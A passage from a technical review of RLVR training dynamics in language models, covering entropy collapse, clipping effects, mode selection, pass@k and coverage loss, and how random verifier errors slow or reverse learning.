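Multiplying each group's size by its mean gives its contribution to the overall mean. The top half of the tokens adds 0.076 and the bottom half subtracts about 0.073, so two much larger effects nearly cancel, leaving a net of about 0.003. The top 0.2% adds about 0.006, which is only 8% of the top half's contribution to lowering entropy but twice the net figure. Without these outliers, entropy would have risen slightly instead of falling.

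*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* describes a similar imbalance, in which tokens that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, attribute collapse to premature overconfidence at a few critical decision points. They report that restraining about 5% of tokens was enough to sustain diverse reasoning.

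It makes sense that the fall in entropy is concentrated at a few positions, because most tokens in an answer have little entropy to lose. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a small Qwen2.5 model working on grade-school arithmetic problems. Even before training, the most probable token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions. After 360 steps, the share of such positions was 92%.

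The effect is also more concentrated in failed answers than in successful ones. Yu and colleagues found that the top 1% of tokens accounted for between 70% and 93% of the positive covariance in failed answers, and between 5% and 13% in successful ones. These ranges exclude GTPO, where ties made the top group far larger than 1%, and the Clip-Cov run that broke down. The cut-off for the top 1% differs between successes and failures, so the figures compare how concentrated the covariance is, not how much of it there is.

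### Clipping and random rewards

Clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, has its own effect on entropy. This effect is easiest to see when the reward is random. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a random reward would mean that each sampled token gets an advantage of +1 or −1 by coin toss.

An update on the rare token changes entropy nine times as much as an update on the common one, but the policy samples the rare token only one-ninth as often. Because the reward is random, each token is equally likely to be rewarded or penalised. Without clipping, the rises and falls in entropy therefore cancel to a first approximation.

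Clipping upsets this balance. The upper limit lowers entropy compared with no clipping, because it restrains only the rare token (a token with probability 0.9 can never reach it) and blocks increases in that token's probability that would have raised entropy. The lower limit raises entropy, because it prevents the rare token from losing still more probability.

Park and colleagues prove a version of this for positions where one token has nearly all the probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token must have a probability of at least about 98.7%. In their arithmetic experiment, the top token had a probability of 99% or more at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions, but not those where more than one token has a real chance of being sampled, which account for most of the entropy.

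The experiments fill much of that gap. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on random rewards, with three seeds. Loosening or tightening each limit moved entropy in the predicted direction. When both limits were at the usual 20%, the upper one had the stronger effect and entropy fell, even though the reward contained no information about the answers. This may be partly because the limits are not symmetric in logits. Raising a rare token's probability by 20% takes a logit increase of about 0.18, while lowering it by 20% takes a decrease of about 0.22.

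In another experiment, which used true rewards and a standard optimiser, Park and colleagues copied a 3-billion-parameter model after its first update and changed only the clipping in the second. The upper clipping limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. These changes are small, but they come from a single update. Jin and colleagues found that the limits moved entropy in the same directions over whole training runs, and that taking more updates per batch sped up whichever change was already under way.

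Collapse also has causes other than clipping. When the upper clipping limit was removed and the lower one kept, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under true ones. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* reports a rapid collapse even when GRPO took only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect.

The random-reward result means falling entropy is not evidence that a model is learning the task. Park and colleagues saw entropy fall in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. They contrast this with earlier work by Shao and colleagues, where random rewards clearly improved Qwen models' scores but helped Llama and Olmo models little or not at all. The most likely explanation is that narrowing strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, and this happened to help Qwen.

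### Testing entropy as a warning sign

Average token entropy can fall because accuracy improves, even if correct answers remain as varied as before. Suppose successful answers have an average entropy of 0.2 per token and failed ones 0.4. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, the overall average drops from 0.34 to 0.26, though neither kind of answer has become less varied. Yu and colleagues did find higher token entropy in failed answers than in successful ones, at all 12 endpoints they examined. The difference remained clear at 10 of the 12 when they compared only answers to the same questions.

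Their six-algorithm experiment showed that entropy could not be used to rank training methods by accuracy. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the best score on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, at 65.4%. KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored 62.6%. GTPO scored 61.0% despite its near-zero entropy, and in the larger model it beat KL-Cov by 71.0% to 68.6%. The entropy curve would therefore have been a poor reason to stop the GTPO runs, at least as far as accuracy was concerned.

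The larger model trained with Clip-Cov, whose accuracy collapsed from 60.8% to 0.2%, had the opposite problem. Clip-Cov is an entropy control. It discards the updates for a few tokens with unusually high covariance, which should slow the loss of entropy, but it did not prevent the breakdown. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for the checkpoint before the collapse, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

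Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself. Almost every rollout failed, so most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Answer length and the share of answers with a boxed result showed the breakdown directly, and both are as easy to log as entropy.

Single runs of one model family can't show how often entropy misleads.

While training a model only on mathematics, Jin and colleagues measured the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on one for following instructions, and between −0.15 and +0.42 on five sets of mathematics problems. Because the sign of the correlation changes from task to task, a fall in entropy is not much use as a warning.

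Entropy is more informative about variety. It correlated positively with pass@64 on all five of the same sets of mathematics problems, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59. Park and colleagues trained a model with 15 combinations of clipping limits and found that higher entropy went with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. This fits the results for GTPO, which had the lowest pass@64 and the largest loss of correct strategies at each model size.

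Entropy collapse is also associated with worse calibration, meaning that a model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. Before training, the model generally gave correct answers higher probabilities. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. An entropy penalty made the problem worse, and an entropy bonus reduced it. A collapsed policy may therefore be almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, which makes errors harder to detect from its probabilities.

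High entropy does not show that training is going well either, because it can reflect rambling as well as useful variety. In one regularised run in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, entropy surged after about 400 steps, and the answers became longer and increasingly unconstrained.

### Low entropy makes mistakes harder to undo

Even when low entropy does no immediate harm, it limits what further training can change. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a GRPO run that had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps. Its test score levelled off around the same time, while a method that kept entropy stable kept improving. According to the paper's theory, a policy stops changing once its entropy runs out, because new samples provide no new information.

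How much low entropy matters depends on which answer dominates. Suppose one policy gives the right answer to a question 99% of the time and a particular wrong answer the other 1%, while another policy has these proportions reversed. Both have an entropy of 0.056 nats over their final answers, and in both, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain the less common answer. The accurate policy loses a little variety, but the other policy can learn the right answer from the reward only in those few groups.

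A faulty verifier would not change the entropy curve, because the advantages in the covariance formula come from whatever reward the training uses. If the common token in the two-token example is wrong but the verifier accepts it, entropy still falls from 0.325 to 0.199 as the token's probability rises to 0.95. Finding out whether the policy has settled on a right or wrong answer requires checking its answers with a verifier that doesn't have the same fault.

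## How a correct reward can still select a worse way of answering

An accurate verifier rewards only correct answers, so in the three-mode example the expected update eventually favours the mode that is right most often. A worse mode can still become dominant if the better one disappears from the samples before that happens, or if the worse mode earns more reward on the training problems but does worse on others.

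### Three styles of solution in one model

To see which mode wins, one has to know which modes the model started with, and the developers of models such as Qwen don't publish their pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pretrained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training text combined general mathematical documents with up to three sets of worked solutions, each in a recognisable style:

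| Dataset | Problems with solutions | Style |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function, always with the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Code between special tags, then a final answer |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language with a boxed answer |

The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for matching the answer key and 0 otherwise. Most runs used PPO and made ten passes over the questions.

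A small model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost only TinyGSM-style functions before the end of the first pass, and its accuracy rose fastest during that period. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers improved by about 5 points, while pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. TinyGSM was usually the small models' most accurate style after pretraining, so this run lost variety by converging on a good mode.

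The most common style at the start did not always win. One small model, trained on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, yet it switched to TinyGSM within the first pass of reinforcement learning. The expected update can explain this switch. If the other 10% of answers earn no reward, the TinyGSM style gains on the OpenMathInstruct1 style from the first step as long as it is correct about 9% more often in relative terms, for instance 33% of the time against 30%.

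Doubling OpenMathInstruct1 from four to eight passes reversed the outcome. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but the model converged almost entirely on the OpenMathInstruct1 style. Its accuracy finished below that of the four-pass model and fell further near the end of training. The same styles came to dominate under GRPO, and the eight-pass run lost accuracy without recovering. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning, and it is the clearest example here of a correct reward selecting a worse mode.

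The researchers don't establish why this happened. The style that was less accurate on the test questions may have been more accurate on the training questions. The reward came from the GSM8K training set, which was also a source for OpenMathInstruct1, and eight passes over that data may have taught the model to solve those questions in that style. Comparing the two styles on the training questions would test this. Another possibility is that a style becomes more accurate with training, so whichever style gets an early lead also gets more of the updates that would make it accurate.

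### Larger models and stronger penalties

Unlike the fixed rewards in the three-mode example, accuracies change during training. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets converged on ordinary language, even though that was its rarest style at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. When pretrained on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the large model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style. In both cases, it finished with higher accuracy than its smaller counterpart.

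A style that starts out less accurate is therefore not necessarily worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to solve problems in words, while the small one relied on simpler code. Consistent with this, a large model that had seen only TinyGSM solutions ended up less accurate than one that had also seen OpenMathInstruct2.

With PPO, a stronger KL penalty preserved more variety. At the usual coefficient of 0.001, the three-style small model lost nearly everything except TinyGSM. At 0.01, it kept some ordinary-language answers, pass@64 held steady, and accuracy ended at about the same level, so removing the other styles completely had brought little or no benefit. But with GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM even at 0.01, perhaps because that implementation put the penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

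Outputs kept narrowing within the winning style. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the comment that opens each function, but settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. The choice can't affect the program's result, so the reward was the same either way.

### How training on one problem affects another

A strategy that works well on most training problems may be a poor one for the rest. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, studied how an update on one problem changes the answers to others. For a small learning rate η, reinforcing answer y to problem x changes the log-probability of answer y′ to problem x′ by about

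η × K × A

Here A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. When K is positive, training that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. If answers in the same style have similar gradients, rewarding a natural-language solution to an easy problem will also make natural-language answers to harder problems more likely, whether or not those answers are right.

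One study trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. It also sampled four answers to every training problem from each base model and tracked how the probabilities of those answers changed. As training went on, each update changed these probabilities more, and the correct answers became less likely. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy rose, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

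On one of those benchmarks, Minerva, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Pass@256 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8% → 24.0% | 70.7% → 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6% → 29.4% | 66.9% → 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% → 15.8% | 49.3% → 50.7% |

When the policy's probability of producing the base model's correct answers fell more between two checkpoints, pass@128 also tended to fall more. Interference is therefore a plausible cause, though general narrowing could produce both declines. The lower probability alone doesn't prove that the policy has lost the ability to solve those problems, since it may now solve them in different words.

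Clipping offered little protection because it only acts on the answers in the current batch and can't limit side effects on other answers. The extent to which probability ratios fell outside the clipping range stayed stable on the training batches but grew steadily on the tracked answers.

### Do confident wrong answers grow?

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that on-policy sampling, in which a policy learns from its own answers, strengthens confident wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Their trained models increasingly produced answers that were already likely under the base model, whether or not they were right. Accuracy tended to rise on problems where correct answers were likely under the base model and to fall where they were unlikely.

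Part of their explanation concerns what happens when training penalises a sampled wrong answer. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 80% of the time, another wrong answer 18% of the time, and the correct answer 2% of the time. REINFORCE samples the 18% answer and gives it an advantage of −1. With a deliberately large step size of 1, the probabilities become 94.7%, 4.2% and 1.1%. The most common wrong answer gains all the probability the other two lose, and the correct answer's probability falls by almost half even though it was not sampled.

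This effect does not carry over directly to GRPO. If each answer has its own logit, GRPO leaves the logits of answers outside the sampled group unchanged, and it makes no update when every answer in the group is wrong. Even with REINFORCE, the expected update lowers the logit of the most common wrong answer the most. With an accurate verifier, confident wrong answers should therefore gain probability mainly through sampling noise or updates on other problems. The evidence for interference matters more to the argument.

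Qwen models, for example, can solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Reasoning in language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the share of code solutions fell steadily during training. The models also shifted to language on Minerva, where code had initially been more accurate.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Minerva still rose by seven points, although training had spread the strategy that was initially worse for that benchmark. It is also unclear whether code would have remained the better strategy, since the large model in *Echo Chamber* improved at a style that had started out less accurate.

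To reduce interference, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a forward-KL penalty. The larger Qwen model then reached 30.4% accuracy on Minerva and a pass@256 of 71.7%, both higher than with GRPO. This fits their account, but they changed the training problems and the penalty together, so the result does not show that easy problems caused the original decline.

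### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the broader argument about what RLVR adds to a model. It compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

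With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by guessing, so the researchers read the solutions to GSM8K questions that a model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. For the base model, 24 of 25 such questions had at least one solution with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They found similar curves in coding, where guessing is much harder because an answer must pass a set of tests. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample without adding new reasoning patterns, and that the base model limits what it can achieve.

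A fall in pass@k is a loss of correctness, but it rarely means that a wrong answer has displaced a dominant right one. Suppose a base model already answers a problem wrongly on 98% of attempts, and the trained model never solves it. Pass@128 for that problem drops from 92% to zero, while accuracy drops by only two percentage points.

### Choosing a strategy for each type of problem

Reinforcement can favour different ways of answering on different problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model arithmetic problems modulo 11, with the numbers relabelled so that it couldn't rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

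The model could reason forward through the operations or work backward by undoing them. Either strategy can solve either type of problem, but forward reasoning is easier for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of one or both strategies, using problems with two to five operations, and then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine. Accuracy on the longer problems was:

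| Strategies in the examples | Evaluation, before and after GRPO | Inversion, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that had seen both strategies chose between them at random at first. Within about 40 steps of GRPO, it learned to match each strategy to the right type of problem. When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the answers used forward reasoning, and accuracy on the mixture was still near-perfect. The model kept using the rarer strategy because that strategy solved the other 10% of problems.

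This makes any count of modes over a whole dataset harder to interpret. Forward reasoning would appear to dominate even though the policy was choosing the better strategy for each problem. The GSM8K experiments may have ended with one style because one style was good enough for all the questions. Here, the wording of each problem also revealed which strategy to use.

Some of the paper's runs suggest that this kind of selection can fail. At five times the usual learning rate, the model with both strategies finished with an average reward of 51–54% in three of four settings, compared with 96–98% at the usual rate. That is close to what the single-strategy models achieved, so the policy may have started using one strategy for everything. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report only the rewards for these runs, so the runs could also have failed in some other way.

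The choice of training problems mattered even when only one strategy was available. After GRPO on the short problems, the forward-only model's overall accuracy on the longer, harder ones fell from 57.0% to 48.0%. The reward was correct, but it applied to problems the model could already solve.

### When training builds something new

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies emerge, but Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a transformer on a made-up grammar in which certain strings of letters can be replaced by a single letter. The model had to reduce a long string to one target letter and write out all the replacements within 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single replacements than would fit within that limit.

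On the 32 hardest test problems, the pretrained model found no solutions in 1,024 attempts per problem. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at those difficulty levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine replacements. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", the model can reduce "bae" directly to "a". The pretraining data contained only single replacements.

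The experiment also shows that GRPO can remove a wrong habit that the reward doesn't penalize. The checker tested the format and the final letter but not whether each replacement was valid, so an answer with an illegal shortcut could still earn full reward. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful answers, produced many such shortcuts, while GRPO produced far fewer.

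Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and the illegal shortcut appears in one success and four failures. GRPO assigns an advantage of +1.73 to each success and −0.58 to each failure, so the advantages of the rollouts containing the shortcut sum to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.6, and GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the shortcut from the successful answer. GRPO discourages the shortcut only because it appears in a larger share of failures than of successes. If the shortcut reliably led to the target letter, GRPO would reinforce it too.

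Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty where step-by-step solutions were too long, the model trained with GRPO solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Every correct solution from the trained model used at least one valid combined step.

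These results contradict the view that RLVR can only make complete existing solutions more likely. However, the length limit ruled out the models' existing method and so gave shortcuts an unusually large advantage. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary mathematics problems.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out combinations in 64 attempts. After GRPO, two models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average accuracy of 47.6%. Before GRPO, Gemma-3-1B had solved six of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts.

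After only 100 examples of combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the test problems on one attempt and 18.0% within 64 attempts (pass@64). GRPO then raised these figures to 45.2% and 48.2%. Reinforcement can therefore increase both accuracy and pass@64 if the model occasionally samples a complete solution. If it never does, GRPO does not correct the wrong answers.

### Losing solutions at the first step

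Pass@k measures whether a policy can solve a problem at all, but not how many different solutions it can find. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured how many a policy finds in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could calculate coverage, the share of these solutions that a policy found in 320 attempts per problem.

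They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and tested it on 150 new problems:

| Training step | Accuracy | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Coverage first rose, because the base model rarely followed the required format. It then fell by two-thirds from its level at step 50, ending slightly above the base model's. In a separate, publicly available GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of the model, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 42.9% between steps 25 and 450, while coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

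Most of the narrowing occurred at the start of the answer. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and measured how much training reduced the likelihood of each part of a fixed solution. The reduction per token was 16 times larger before the first operation than after it in the PPO run, and 11 times larger in the GRPO run.

The researchers then supplied the openings that the trained PPO model rarely chose. This raised its rate of completing a valid solution with such an opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. The earlier checkpoint reached only 11.3% with the same help, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it now rarely started. These solutions were easier to recover than their rarity suggested. However, the model still failed in nearly four out of five attempts, so the opening was not the only obstacle.

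This pattern also appeared in larger Qwen models on six mathematics benchmarks, where the variety of first calculations fell during training. On those longer problems, errors after the opening were also an important limit on performance.

Part of the decline in Countdown was a loss of correctness. For 36% of the problems that the PPO model had solved at step 50, none of the 320 attempts at step 275 was correct. On the problems that it could solve throughout, coverage still roughly halved as the policy lost alternative solutions.

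## Random errors in the reward: slower learning, no learning or reversal

A verifier that makes mistakes can directly reward wrong answers. The harm depends largely on whether the policy can learn a pattern in the mistakes.

*Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a grading server makes random errors if it fails 10% of correct programs regardless of their content. A checker that rejects "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5" makes a non-random error, because the error depends on the answer's format and a policy can learn to write decimals. When errors are random, a policy can't make a wrong answer more likely to pass by writing it differently, and the false-positive and false-negative rates describe the verifier completely.

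### The gap between correct and wrong answers

Let FP and FN be the two error rates. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − FN and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference is 1 − FN − FP, which is Youden's index J. GRPO subtracts the group mean from every reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ. Rad and colleagues therefore get

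expected advantage if correct − expected advantage if wrong = J/σ

The errors also change σ. If a share w of the policy's answers is wrong, the average reward is q = (1 − FN)(1 − w) + FP × w. In a large group, σ = √(q(1 − q)). For a policy that gets 80% of its answers wrong, this gives:

| FP | FN | J | Average reward q | σ | Gap J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 2.50 |
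| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.474 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.58 | 0.494 | −0.20 |

In the second row, J is 30% lower than for a perfect verifier, but the gap is 41% smaller because the errors also make the rewards more variable, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, which skips this division, the gap would equal J.

A verifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for J. If 80% of answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects every answer is 80% accurate, but its J is zero and the policy learns nothing from it.

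Rad and colleagues put the gap into the replicator equation and get the speed at which the share of wrong answers changes:

rate of change of w = −η (J/σ) [w(1 − w)]² C

C is the chance that two correct answers use the same mode plus the chance that two wrong answers do. Every factor except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, they have no systematic tendency either way. Rad and colleagues call this change at zero a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing at a fixed temperature.

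The other factors affect only the speed. Progress is slow when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. It is also slower when the wrong answers are varied. With one correct mode and one wrong mode, C is 2. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over ten modes, C is 1.1, and the wrong answers disappear only slightly more than half as fast.

Training at J = 0 still changes the policy. If each answer's reward is decided by a coin toss, all eight answers in a group get the same reward less than 1% of the time, so almost every group produces an update. These updates cancel on average, but the policy can still drift in any single run, and the earlier results on random drift suggest that it will lose variety as it does.

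### When wrong answers compete to win

With a good verifier, the most common correct mode tends to displace the other correct modes, while the wrong modes become more equal as they disappear. A negative J reverses both effects. Suppose J is negative and a policy gives the correct answer 20% of the time and three wrong answers 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. Among themselves, the wrong answers have shares of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%, and the threshold for growth within that group is the sum of the squared shares, 46.9%. Only the most common wrong answer exceeds this threshold, so it grows relative to the other two while all three grow relative to the correct answer, and in the limit the policy gives only that wrong answer.

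One wrong mode can therefore become dominant even without a flaw in the verifier to exploit, if the verifier rewards wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. In the last row of the table, a wrong answer earns the reward 60% of the time and a correct one 50%, a difference that someone reading a sample of verdicts could easily miss. If they did notice, they could fix it by reversing every verdict, which turns J = −0.1 into J = 0.1.

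### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty stops the policy from going all the way in either direction. Korbak and colleagues' formula for the best penalised policy shows how far it goes. With random errors, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds that for a wrong one by J, so the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by exp(J/β). If the reference model is right 20% of the time, the best policy is right this often:

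| J | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −0.1 | 18% | 8% | 0.001% |

With a very weak penalty, accuracy ends up near 0% or 100%, as in the unpenalised theory, but with a stronger penalty it changes smoothly as J passes through zero.

Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative result by adding the penalty to their equation for w. The policy settles at a single stable mixture of correct and wrong answers. When J is negative, that mixture contains more wrong answers than the reference model's output but always includes some correct ones. In their version, which follows GRPO's updates, the equilibrium also depends on the learning rate and on how concentrated the modes are.

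When J is positive and there is no penalty, noise in theory delays learning but leaves the final accuracy unchanged, a result that Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". With the penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy. At β = 0.1, a verifier with J = 0.3 leads to a policy that is right 83% of the time, however long training continues.

### A test on Python problems

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They had 10,239 training problems and 594 validation problems, each with a set of tests. They treated the test results as the truth and flipped them at random to get the error rates they wanted. Each run used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and lasted 1,410 steps. These are the average validation accuracies over five runs per setting:

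| J | FP | FN | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The base model scored about 12.8%. Accuracy rose clearly when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. A final score of 0.16% means the model solved about one of the 594 problems.

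The direction of learning therefore changes where the theory predicts. The theory's predictions about speed can also be checked roughly. For a problem on which 12.8% of answers are correct, the next table gives the initial gap in expected advantage as a percentage of the gap with a perfect verifier. The J/σ formula assumes a very large group, so the table also includes an exact calculation for groups of eight. The last column gives the measured change in accuracy as a percentage of the change in the error-free run.

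| Errors | Gap, large group | Gap, group of eight | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% FP, 10% FN | 52% | 61% | 73% |
| 70% FN | 52% | 33% | 40% |
| 70% FP | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| 50% FP, 50% FN | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 60% FP, 50% FN | −7% | −8% | −158% |

For positive J, the group-of-eight figures rank the four settings correctly and are reasonably close to the measurements. The large-group formula predicts too much improvement for the run with 70% false negatives, where only 3.8% of the initial answers would earn a reward, so about 73% of groups of eight would contain no reward and produce no update.

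Some of this agreement may be luck, because real problems vary in difficulty instead of all being at 12.8%, and an initial push only roughly predicts what happens over 1,410 steps.

In the run with J = −0.1, the gap is less than a third as large as in either run with J = 0.3, so accuracy should have fallen slowly. Instead, it fell by four to seven times as much as it rose in those runs.

Rad and colleagues suggest that truncation may be part of the explanation. As a policy gets worse, it may write longer answers that exceed the length limit. Their software gave truncated answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and can push J further below zero. For example, if truncation cut off 10% of otherwise correct answers, the share of correct answers rewarded would fall from 50% to 45%, and J would fall from −0.10 to −0.15. But if it cut off wrong answers just as often, their reward rate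 would fall from 60% to 54%, and J would be −0.09. So this explanation requires truncation to affect correct answers more. Truncation would also penalise long answers, which a policy can learn to avoid by writing less.

Another possible reason is that failing is easier to learn than succeeding. Each problem needs its own correct program, but one bad habit, such as leaving out a needed line, can break all of them. When J is negative, the small pushes from thousands of problems all favour such a habit, and they add up because the problems share weights. The equation for w treats each problem separately, so it leaves out this effect. This would explain why the theory predicts direction and modest gains well but badly underestimates a collapse.

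### Whether false positives are worse than false negatives

At J = 0.3, the policy did better with 70% false negatives than with 70% false positives, because GRPO divides J by σ, which is larger with false positives. On a problem with 12.8% correct answers, the verifier with false negatives rewards few answers, all of them correct. The verifier with false positives rewards 74% of answers, only about one in six of them correct, and its rewards vary more.

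This advantage reverses once the policy is right more than half the time:

| Share of correct answers | Gap with 70% FN | Gap with 70% FP |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 2.47 |

When nearly every answer is correct, the verifier with no false negatives almost always gives the reward, and it withholds the reward only from wrong answers.

Rad and colleagues derive this late advantage. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any. They cite these rates to support their finding that false negatives were more tolerable, but the faster decline, 1/t², belongs to the verifier with false positives, which did worse in the experiment. The runs never got past 21% accuracy, so the late-stage rates have little bearing on them.

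*Checking the Checkers* uses this experiment to argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. That is reasonable for hard problems, but for problems the policy usually solves, the same theory suggests the opposite, at least when the errors are random.

The two rates also complicate the claim that noise only slows learning. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training with a verifier with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. This rule is exact in their model if GRPO doesn't divide by σ. If it does, the delay grows as the policy improves. According to their late-stage formulas, training with a verifier that has 20% false positives and 10% false negatives takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one to cut wrong answers to 1%, but about 21 times as many to cut them to 0.01%. On any realistic budget, such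 a delay would look like lower final accuracy. Rad and colleagues accept that 1,410 steps can't show whether the noisy runs would catch up.

### How many flipped labels a policy can tolerate

A reward can contain far more errors than one might expect from the Python runs and still produce a large improvement. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for a chosen share of the questions. With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed.

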